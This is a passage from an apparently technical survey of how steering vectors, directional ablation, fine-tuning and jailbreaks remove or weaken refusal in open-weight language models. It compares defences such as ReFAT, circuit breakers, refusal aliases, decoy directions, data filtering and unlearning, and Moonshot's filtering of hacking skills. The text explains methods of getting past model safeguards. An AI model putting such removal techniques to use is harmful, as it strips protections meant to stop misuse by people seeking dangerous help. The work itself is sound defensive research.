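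The audit also found that a vector toward opposing LGBTQ rights happened to point along the refusal direction. It reduced attack success but also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A developer who judged vectors by attack success alone would have counted it as a safety improvement.

Removing the overlap helped much less than it does in the toy example. When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each vector, the average shift in attack success shrank by about 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models and 11 percent in the smallest. They suggest two reasons. Refusal probably involves several directions, so a vector can avoid one and still disturb the others. Later layers can also turn a change that doesn't affect refusal at first into one that does.

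Vectors that a business might well want can also have these side effects. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested a compliance vector, meant to reduce needless refusals, and a vector meant to make the model answer in JSON, a standard data format. One automated attack's success rate rose from 20 percent to 34 percent with the compliance vector and to 26 percent with the JSON vector.

### Separating the safety cost from the useful effect

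If the refusal direction is the wrong thing to subtract, a developer can search for a better one. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published such a method in August 2026. It starts with an unknown direction $b$ of length one, removes it from the steering vector $v$, and adjusts $b$ until the result is as safe as possible within two limits:

$$v^* = v - (v \cdot b)\,b, \qquad \text{choose } b \text{ to minimise } L_{\text{safety}} \text{ with } L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon \text{ and } L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0 .$$

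The safety term measures how much less likely the steered model is to refuse harmful requests than the unsteered one. The effect term measures how far the model's answers with the repaired vector drift from its answers with the original vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the drift the developer will accept. The last term stops the method from making the model refuse more harmless requests. The procedure gives more weight to any limit that is broken.

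The test covered three models, three easily steered behaviours and seven kinds of attack, three of which were absent from training. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

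Some cases were much worse than the averages. For the Llama model, the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and attack rose from 4.7 percent without steering to 51.2 percent with it. Removing the refusal direction left the rate at 51.4 percent, while the learned direction reduced it to 8.3 percent. The repaired vectors kept between 88 and 113 percent of the intended effect, depending on the model, and false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

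Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci removed them in one Llama experiment, attack success fell slightly further, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the steering no longer produced the intended behaviour. A developer who reports only a lower attack success rate may have built a model that refuses too much.

This looks like the best repair so far for a vendor that offers adjustable controls for tone or style, though the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. It repairs one vector at a time, so a customer who makes a new vector or combines several has to repeat the repair and the testing.

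### Vectors that carry broader harm

Some steering vectors have harmful effects that don't come from a chance overlap with refusal. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause the same problem. They measured the average change that fine-tuning on insecure code made to a model's activations, then added that change to the original model's activations as a steering vector.

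On two sets of harmful requests, the original Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers. When the model was steered with the vector, 23 percent of its answers to one set and 35 percent to the other were harmful and coherent. The fine-tuned copy's rates were lower, at 20 and 29 percent. Steering raised the rate in all six models in the study, with a high of 62 percent for Qwen2.5-32B.

As Cao and colleagues increased the vector's strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent to 37 percent and then fell to zero. At that last setting only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the model had stopped working rather than become safe. Testing only the maximum strength could therefore miss the dangerous part of the range.

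This is weaker evidence of broad misalignment than the title suggests, because both test sets consist of harmful requests and a model could score badly just by losing its refusals. Emergent misalignment as first described also appears in open-ended conversation, sometimes in models that still refuse direct harmful requests. The experiments do show that the vector's origin matters, since vectors from fine-tuning on secure code produced no comparable rise. A developer should treat a steering vector from an outside source like untrusted software and test the model with the vector applied.

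### Comparing five designs

The developer can limit the control's range, allow adjustment in only one direction, remove its overlap with refusal, build it into the weights, or keep it on a server. All five can prevent some accidents by ordinary users, but only keeping the control on a server stops someone who wants to remove it.

| Design | Accidents by ordinary users | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
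| Limited range | Prevents most, if the limit suits borderline requests | Doesn't prevent it |
| One-way dial | Prevents accidental reversal | Doesn't prevent it |
| Overlap removed | Prevents many side effects of other dials | Doesn't prevent it |
| Control compiled into the weights | Prevents accidental switching off, though fine-tuning can wear it down | Doesn't prevent it |
| Control kept on a server | Prevents them | Prevents it while the weights stay private |

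A limit on the dial's range has to be low enough for the requests that are hardest to protect. In the toy example, a maximum just below 0.75 protects the request that starts at 4 but lets through the one that starts at 3. Lowering the limit to protect both leaves the tone dial with less than a quarter of its normal strength. Removing the overlap first is better, because the dial can then keep most of its range.

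A one-way dial prevents an operator from entering a negative value by mistake. It doesn't protect against the tone vector, which weakens refusal when turned in its intended direction, or against a vector whose effect is inverted. The developer has to test which direction is safe before blocking the other.

Compiling the control into the weights means editing them so that steering is built into the model. This adds no running time and leaves no separate step for a user to forget. *MidSteer* (2026) suggests this for safety policies that apply to a whole model. Editing a weight matrix can shrink or enlarge a component already present in the activations, but it can't add a fixed amount to them. *WAQS* (2026) does this by also changing the constants that some layers add to their output.

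For refusal, enlarging the existing component often affects harmless requests less than adding a constant does. In the toy example, enlarging it by half takes the harmful request from 4 to 6 and the harmless one from 1 to 1.5, which is still below the refusal level of 2.5. Adding a constant 2 would also take the harmful request to 6, but it would raise the harmless one to 3, and the model would refuse it. However, enlarging the component does little against a harmful request disguised well enough to produce almost no refusal component. Caps and floors can't be built into a weight matrix, because they act only past a threshold and a matrix applies the same transformation to every activation.

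Compiled controls can also fade with further training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built edits into five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models further in ordinary ways. An edit to suppress refusals cut the average refusal rate from 90 percent to 6 percent. Fine-tuning on a general dataset brought the rate back to 61 percent, even though only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Training on a reward model's scores instead left it at 7 percent. An edit for shorter answers lost about a quarter of its effect on average after fine-tuning on the general dataset, and all of its effect in one model.

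In every run, training reversed less than 1 percent of the edit, so other changes to the weights had evidently restored the old behaviour. Glass and colleagues didn't test an edit that strengthens refusal, but a customer's training data could plausibly undo its effect in the same way if the data rewards compliance. Whoever fine-tunes the model therefore has to test its behaviour again, because checking that the edit is still in the file is not enough. Someone who deliberately trains against the safeguard can remove it anyway.

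On a server, customers can't change the vector, the strength or the rule for when to steer. The operator can also recalculate the vector after each round of training. But if the developer also publishes the model's weights, the control protects only the people who use the hosted version.

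## Making refusal harder to remove

A downloaded model has only the safeguards in its weights, and for most chat models the main one is refusal. Since 2024, researchers have published several ways to make refusal slower to remove, or to make removing it do more damage to the model. Most of these defences work well against the attack they were built to stop, but much less well against an attacker who adapts.

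### Why refusal is a small target

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the 13 chat models they studied. In a model like gpt-oss-120b, that direction would be one dimension out of 2,880. The model's knowledge of chemistry or computer security doesn't depend on that direction, so removing it leaves nearly all of the knowledge intact.

Refusal is probably easy to remove because of how developers add it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities and rarely removes them. It cites a comparison of fine-tuning to a wrapper around a stable set of abilities. Refusal training teaches the model when to decline, which is much less to learn than the subjects it declines to discuss.

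Jailbreak prompts don't change the weights, but they also seem to work by suppressing the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, collected prompts that had succeeded under four jailbreak methods on three models. All four methods shifted the models' activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. A developer who strengthens refusal against tampering may therefore get some protection against jailbreaks too.

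### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

Later work showed that more than one direction affects refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradually adjusting a candidate direction instead of subtracting average activations. They found regions of up to five dimensions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction affects refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if changing one leaves the other unaffected, and they found several refusal directions that met this stricter test.

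A defender who guards only the direction found by subtracting averages may leave others exposed, but the existence of several directions doesn't mean that refusal has many backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those for hate speech, unclear questions and tasks the model can't perform. Typical pairs had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Steering along any of them still made the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests, to almost the same degree. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. One direction made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it cite safety or the law.

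All 11 kinds of refusal shared a large common component. In three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing that component stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals of harmful prompts. Refusal in these models evidently involves more than one direction but still takes up a very small part of the model.

One defence is to train a model on extended refusals, which spreads the refusal signal across many tokens. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that directional ablation then reduced refusal by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models. In Young's own tests in late 2026, newer models were not uniformly harder to alter than their predecessors, so developers can't count on progress in training to make refusal harder to remove.

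The refusal direction is distinct from the model's representation of whether a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the two signals at different places in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

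To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals have different functions, the researchers added a question after the request about whether it could cause harm. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it makes a model refuse the same request when no such question follows. A model can apparently refuse a request it represents as harmless or answer one it represents as harmful.

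The separation between the harm and refusal directions also appears in GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between them. The harm direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests, whose averages along it were about five standard deviations apart.

The harm signal outlasts refusal, so defenders can still use it. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the signal hardly changed. They used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which caught 75 percent of harmful prompts that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model through persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, caught 17.8 percent of the same prompts. A company that hosts other people's models could run such a detector even on a copy whose refusals someone had removed, but a person with a private copy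 would leave it out.

The developer could also train the model to refuse more reliably when it recognises harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARC* after finding that models often recognise harmful content while writing it, even if a disguised prompt hid the harm at first. Their training makes the harm and refusal signals rise together, both when the model reads the prompt and when it writes the answer. On two models, it cut the average success rate of prompt attacks to less than a quarter of the original. But the study excludes attackers who edit or fine-tune the weights, so it provides no evidence of tamper resistance.

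### Training against disturbed activations

The most direct way to prepare a model for losing its refusal direction is to remove the direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues call this refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. On some training steps, but not all, ReFAT subtracts the refusal component from the activations for a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully.

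The direction moves as the weights change, so the software recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The whole training set has about 10,000 requests. The finished model runs normally, with nothing subtracted.

After this training, the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction fell from 53 to 10 percent on Llama-3-8B, from 93 to 19 percent on Gemma-7B and from 86 to 21 percent on Mistral-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left Llama at 51 percent, so the improvement came from training without the direction rather than from more refusal examples. General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 65.9 to 65.2 percent.

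Yu and colleagues also found that some jailbreak prompts still got past the defence when they pushed the model into another language or heavy slang. This was probably because the harmless examples used to calculate the direction were all in plain English. Developers should calculate the direction from more varied text.

Latent adversarial training makes fewer assumptions about the attack. ("Latent" refers to the model's internal activations.) Instead of removing a known direction, it searches for whatever small disturbance does the most harm. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for a disturbance no longer than $\varepsilon$, each step first finds

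$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} P_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid h + \delta)$$

and then adjusts $\theta$ to make a refusal more likely when the activation is $h + \delta^*$. Sheshadri and colleagues disturb four layers at once, spaced evenly through the model. ReFAT skips the search because it already knows which disturbance to use, and by Yu and colleagues' count it needs about a tenth of the computation.

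The strongest of six prompt attacks originally succeeded against Llama-3-8B 49 percent of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced that to 14 percent, and Sheshadri and colleagues' version, which also disturbed the model's input, reduced it to 7 percent. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. All six attacks worked through text, however, and a model that resists disguised prompts can still lose its refusals to a weight edit.

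Two groups have since tested how well models trained this way resist removal of the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45 percent on a Llama-3-8B model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, which answered 98 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports a rate of 6.8 percent on a published copy that answered only 21 percent of those questions. The two groups may have tested different copies. The second model resisted removal partly because it refused most requests, including harmless ones, and few people would want to use it.

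### Rerouting harmful activations

ReFAT and latent adversarial training both protect the decision to refuse, while circuit breakers are meant to work after that decision has failed. A model writes a harmful answer one token at a time, passing through a sequence of internal states. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train the model to leave this sequence, so that the answer stops or turns into nonsense.

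The training compares the new model's activations, $h_{\text{new}}$, with the original model's, $h_{\text{old}}$, on the same text:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert .$$

The training loss has two terms. The first is smallest when the activations for harmful text are at right angles to their original values. The second penalizes changes to the activations for harmless text. Training begins with most of the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it to the second. Because the method depends on what the model writes and not on how someone got it to start writing, the developer doesn't have to anticipate each attack.

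The average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B over ten test conditions fell from 38 to 4 percent, with almost no change in conversation quality. In one condition, which manipulated the model's activations directly, the rate fell from 91 to 9 percent.

Results on other models are less consistent, so success on Llama is a poor guide to how well a defence will work elsewhere. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, removing the refusal direction succeeded 1.1 percent of the time on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, but 35 percent on Mistral-7B, 65 percent on Gemma-2-9B and 78 percent on Qwen3-8B. On Yi-1.5-9B the attack never succeeded, but the share of harmful requests the model answered without any attack rose from 27 percent before the defence to 50 percent after it. Poor tuning may explain part of this, since the group tried only three to five settings for each rival defence on these models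 and 30 for its own.

### Hiding the refusal signal

Circuit breakers and the two adversarial methods all retrain the model. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, instead edits the weights after training to make the refusal direction harder to find. Where a layer used to write the refusal signal, the edited layer writes a small random pattern, called the alias. The method also edits the later layers that read the signal, so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original. The model should behave as before, but someone comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests sees a much weaker difference.

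Truong measured the results with a refusal score, where a higher number means a stronger tendency to refuse. These scores can't be compared with attack success rates.

| Model | Version | Refusal score, untouched | Refusal score after removal | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | With aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
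| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With aliases | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6% | 69.3% |

On Llama, the score after removal was 2.16 points higher with aliases than without. Removal lowered the original model's score by 4.3 points and the protected model's by 2.4, so the aliases prevented a little under half of the damage, with a small loss of ability. On Gemma, the aliases raised the score after removal by much more, 14.70 points, but it stayed negative, so removal still partly worked. Gemma also lost about two-fifths of its score in school mathematics. Truong attributes this loss to the stronger edit used on Gemma. A weaker edit might do less damage but also give less protection.

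The test covered only one form of removal, and Truong acknowledges that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal. Aliases also help only if the developer adds them before the first release, because an attacker can otherwise work on the unprotected weights that are already public.

### Planting false signals

Decoy Direction Optimization, a method from Muhamed and colleagues, leaves the refusal signal in place rather than hiding it, and adds a much stronger false signal next to it. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction by comparing averages then finds mostly the decoy. Removing the decoy does the model little harm, and refusal survives.

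The method creates decoys by editing a few MLP units that contribute little to the model's normal work. Each edited unit responds to the refusal signal and writes a decoy in a direction at right angles to it. The response grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so it is large for clearly harmful requests and small for harmless ones. The edit is stored in the weights, so the model needs no extra software and runs no slower.

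We can show the effect by adding a second number, for the decoy, to the toy model from the previous section. A harmful request has a refusal component of 4, a harmless one has 1, and the model refuses above 2.5. Suppose an early layer detects the first sign of harm and writes a decoy of 32 for the harmful request and 2 for the harmless one. A later layer writes the refusal component, so the activations there are (4, 32) and (1, 2). The difference between them is (3, 30), which points almost entirely along the decoy direction.

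An attacker who removes the estimated directions throughout the model deletes the decoy in the early layer. The later layer then writes the refusal component of 4. The attacker's direction for that layer barely overlaps with this component, so removing that direction lowers the component only to 3.96, and the model still refuses.

Muhamed and colleagues proved that this overlap, measured from 0 for none to 1 for complete, can be no larger than the amount of refusal signal in the attacker's comparison divided by the comparison's total strength. In the toy example, the limit is 3 divided by about 30, or about 0.1. The more the decoys outweigh everything else in the comparison, the less of the real refusal signal the attacker can remove.

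The proof for decoys assumes that they are at right angles to every direction involved in refusal. But the method enforces this only for the one direction it has estimated in each layer, and refusal probably involves several. The limit also applies only to a single comparison, so it doesn't cover the new comparison an attacker makes by trying again on the changed model.

Decoys share a limited total strength, so adding more makes each one weaker. Four equal decoys are each half as strong as a single decoy. In one experiment, going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of an attack on a single direction from 10 to 27 percent, but lowered the success rate of an attack on 16 directions from 5 to 2 percent. The developer therefore has to choose the number of decoys by guessing which kind of attacker is more likely.

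The decoys also need careful tuning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, random decoys reduced attack success only from 85 to 72 percent. The tuning software uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. It keeps the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and checks that the decoys misdirect a simulated attack. Another term in the tuning objective rewards the model for refusing from the first word. Without that term, the model could meet the other goals by agreeing to help and then refusing mid-sentence.

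The table compares the result with trained defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Representation bending also reshapes activations through training. The first three columns of percentages are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answers when nobody has altered it. The computing times come from other models of similar size and are for one run on a single data-centre processor.

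| Defence | Computing time | Standard attack | Automated weight editing | Adaptive attack, worst case | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1 hour | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 15 hours | 6.8% | 82.3% | – | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 8 hours | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Representation bending | 5 hours | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
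| Decoys | 2 minutes | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

The decoys cut the standard attack's success rate from 85 to 1.8 percent. The best training-based defences did about as well but took far longer. The decoys also kept the rate below 10 percent on five other model families. In the worst case, an attacker who studied the protected model and adapted the attack over as many as eight rounds succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent against the best training-based defence.

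The 1.8 percent figure comes from a version with one decoy in each edited layer, and the 65 percent figure comes from a version with eight groups of decoys. Extra groups weaken protection against the simplest attack, so one model is unlikely to match both figures.

The adaptive attack reduced the models' conversation quality. After eight rounds, the decoy model scored 5.8 out of 10 and the model with ReFAT scored 4.0, compared with 7.9 for the original, unaltered model. This loss makes an altered model less useful to a criminal, so any measure of tamper resistance should include it.

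Muhamed and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who can read and edit the weights and knows about the decoys, but doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy of the original. They argue that most people who remove refusals use ready-made editing tools and don't train anything. That is probably right, but a determined group can fine-tune the model.

They also suggest that hosting sites could add decoys to models that other people have uploaded. This seems much less promising, because the unprotected original of such a model is often already public. Decoys would be more useful for a new fine-tuned version with abilities the original lacks.

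### Choosing a defence

Computing time should matter little to a large developer. Even 15 hours of processor time is trivial next to the 2.1 million used to train gpt-oss-120b, and it would remain a tiny share for a larger model, even though that model would need more. The two-minute edit therefore helps mainly small firms and anyone who has to protect many versions of a model. The loss of usefulness is more serious. A model trained with ReFAT answered only 60 percent of harmless XSTest questions in Muhamed and colleagues' test, although Yu and colleagues had measured 98 percent on their own model. Because results can differ this much, a developer can't rely on either figure and has to test its own model.

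Aliases and decoys have to be in the first public copy of a model, because attackers can still use that copy after the developer releases a retrained version. Many developers also publish the base model from before refusal training, which attackers may find easier to start from.

All of these defences target someone who runs a standard removal tool on their own copy and gives up if it doesn't work. That group may be large, and stopping it is worth a few hours of computing. The decoys' threat model excludes people who can fine-tune a model, and Truong tested aliases only against weight editing. The defences also don't stop anyone from downloading a copy that others have already altered.

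Results against the standard attack poorly predict how a defence will do against a more persistent attacker. All five defences in the table kept the standard attack's success rate below 7 percent, but automated weight editing succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against ReFAT and latent adversarial training, almost as often as with no defence. Circuit breakers did best against the standard attack, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have chosen them, but they did worst of the four defences with a reported result against an adaptive attack.

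ReFAT trains against removal of the refusal direction, and the decoy software tunes itself against a simulated attack, so a low score on the same attack mainly shows that the tuning worked. Attackers also choose their method after the weights are released, and can study them for as long as they like. Young adds that defences built to mislead an estimate of the refusal direction may lose their value if attackers stop relying on that estimate.

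A developer should therefore try several defences on the model it plans to release, attack each in several ways, and compare them by their worst results. It should discard any that make the model refuse many harmless requests. Representation bending would be the best choice on the Llama figures, but the standard attack still succeeded against it 81 percent of the time on Mistral-7B, so the choice will differ between models. Even with the defence that had the best worst-case result in the table, an attacker gets answers to 58 percent of the harmful requests. Such a defence may discourage casual misuse, but it would be reckless to rely on it for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

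## Using safeguards that do not depend on refusal

Someone who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever the model knows and can do. A developer can limit that by leaving dangerous knowledge out of training, keeping the weights where users can't read them, or making the model hard to retrain. Leaving knowledge out works well for biology in small models, but much less well for hacking. Hiding the weights could protect every ability, but users lose much of what they wanted from an open model. Attackers can fairly easily get around resistance to retraining, though it is fairly easy to add to a finished model.

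### Filtering the training data

The fullest public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with the same design but different training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mix with more specialised material.

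The filter has two steps. First, software looks for terms on a blocklist, which another model compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data, and about 92 percent of the web documents passed this way. Second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents estimates whether each remaining document contains hazardous material or ordinary biology. Because the word search needs little computation and settles most cases, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

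O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter dropped every document the blocklist flagged for its wording, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the web text and 9.4 percent of the specialised mix. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the specialised mix, where it dropped about 5 percent. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledge that many of the web documents both filters removed were harmless.

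To measure what the models had learned, the group used a public exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, against 25 percent for guessing, so the group dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also used a second format, with 1,076 questions, that never shows a model the options together and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

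The group then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of it, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which probably cost little more than $100 to rent. That is more than the hour and $60 that engine rules allow a mechanic, but far less than the weeks a determined specialist might spend. The group stopped before the resistance failed, so the result is a lower bound.

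Filtering also still worked after harmless fine-tuning. When the group fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, which they tested with questions on general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning, reading and common sense. Their test of harmless biology covered school and college material but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with what the filter removes. It therefore can't show how the filter would affect vaccine researchers, who are probably the honest users with the most to lose.

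These were small models, trained only until the unfiltered one scored 50 percent on the original exam, and none was a finished chatbot. Larger models learn more from each mention of a fact and may infer missing facts from permitted ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems, along with filtering in many languages.

They also cite research that found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective. Developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say why. A control that users should be unable to remove may thus be missing from the model, and the developer may learn this only at the end of an expensive training run. Even so, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open releases, along with an audit with full access to the model.

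### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. Its main attraction is that it costs less than repeating the training, since the developer can start from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breakers to do this, training the model to scramble its activations whenever it processed text about biological threats. They tested the method alone and with latent adversarial training.

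Unlearning and filtering did about equally well on unaltered models, so a regulator who saw only those scores would have little reason to prefer either. Unlearning was slightly better at suppressing correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the answer options were not shown.

Unlearning of this kind is easier to reverse by tampering than leaving the material out of training, because it mostly hides knowledge and rarely removes it. According to AISI, an attacker can undo current methods in a few minutes with dozens of training examples. If a model was never trained on the material, it has no hidden knowledge to recover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

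O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, on the theory that this would make the correct information harder to teach later than simply leaving it out would. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with obvious changes. Neither version gave convincing extra protection. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' exam scores, perhaps because it exposed them to biology in general and improved their guesses.

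### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A search tool would have much the same effect, since it puts the text it finds into the prompt.

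Circuit breakers help when an attacker supplies information in the prompt, because they act on the subject of the text wherever it comes from. Models with circuit breakers answered poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breakers together gave the best overall protection, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text in the prompt.

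O'Brien and colleagues argue that giving a model a search tool adds only limited danger, since a person could use the tool without the model. This is convincing for a small model that finds an answer in a single abstract, but less so for a large one that can read hundreds of papers, notice which results fit together and help a novice through the difficulties. Filtering should protect best against misuse that depends on hard-to-find facts, and least against misuse that depends on skill in combining public ones.

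The weakness can be useful when a model runs on a server, because the operator can keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and connect the model to it only for approved researchers. A developer could release the filtered weights to everyone and offer that database as a hosted service, which would give the vaccine researcher back some of what the filter removed. Other people could still assemble their own databases.

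### Filtering hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case because so much of it is ordinary programming. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails, running tools and trying again. Developers want a good coding model to have all of these skills.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training, Moonshot tried to filter out security material and tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the security section of the company's October 2026 post on its Kimi blog. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model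 practises tasks and learns from its scores. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the difference on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel and other real software. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models, 33.3 percent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

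The new training added nearly 48 points to Kimi K3's score and would have added 57 without the filter, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the gain. The filter also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But a failure doesn't necessarily protect anybody, because an attacker can usually try again or pick another target.

The released model also made large gains in outside tests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The score rose from 58 to 95 percent on one hacking test, from 41 to 64 percent on a broader security index, and from 13 to 67 percent on a non-security test of general command-line work. Security and general command-line skills evidently grew together, even though Moonshot had removed the security material.

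AISI and its American counterpart had tested Kimi K3 in July. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the new model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months. There is therefore no sign that the filtering put Kimi further behind.

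Timing is probably one reason why filtering did so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the first token, whereas Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Moonshot's filter could only limit what the later training added.

The other is the nature of the skill. Moonshot's test gives the model the source code and the hint to reason from, so it resembles the questions that came with an abstract. Filtering was weak on those questions even for biology. A blocklist can pick out papers on dangerous viruses, but it can't separate debugging that fixes a flaw from debugging that exploits it. Casper and colleagues had already named hacking and defence as abilities that filtering might not be able to separate. They also report that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or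 for tendencies such as toxic language.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that customers have had for three months or longer. The company also sees a benefit for defenders, who can use open models to check old software that rarely gets a security review. That benefit is real, and a stronger filter might have reduced it, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

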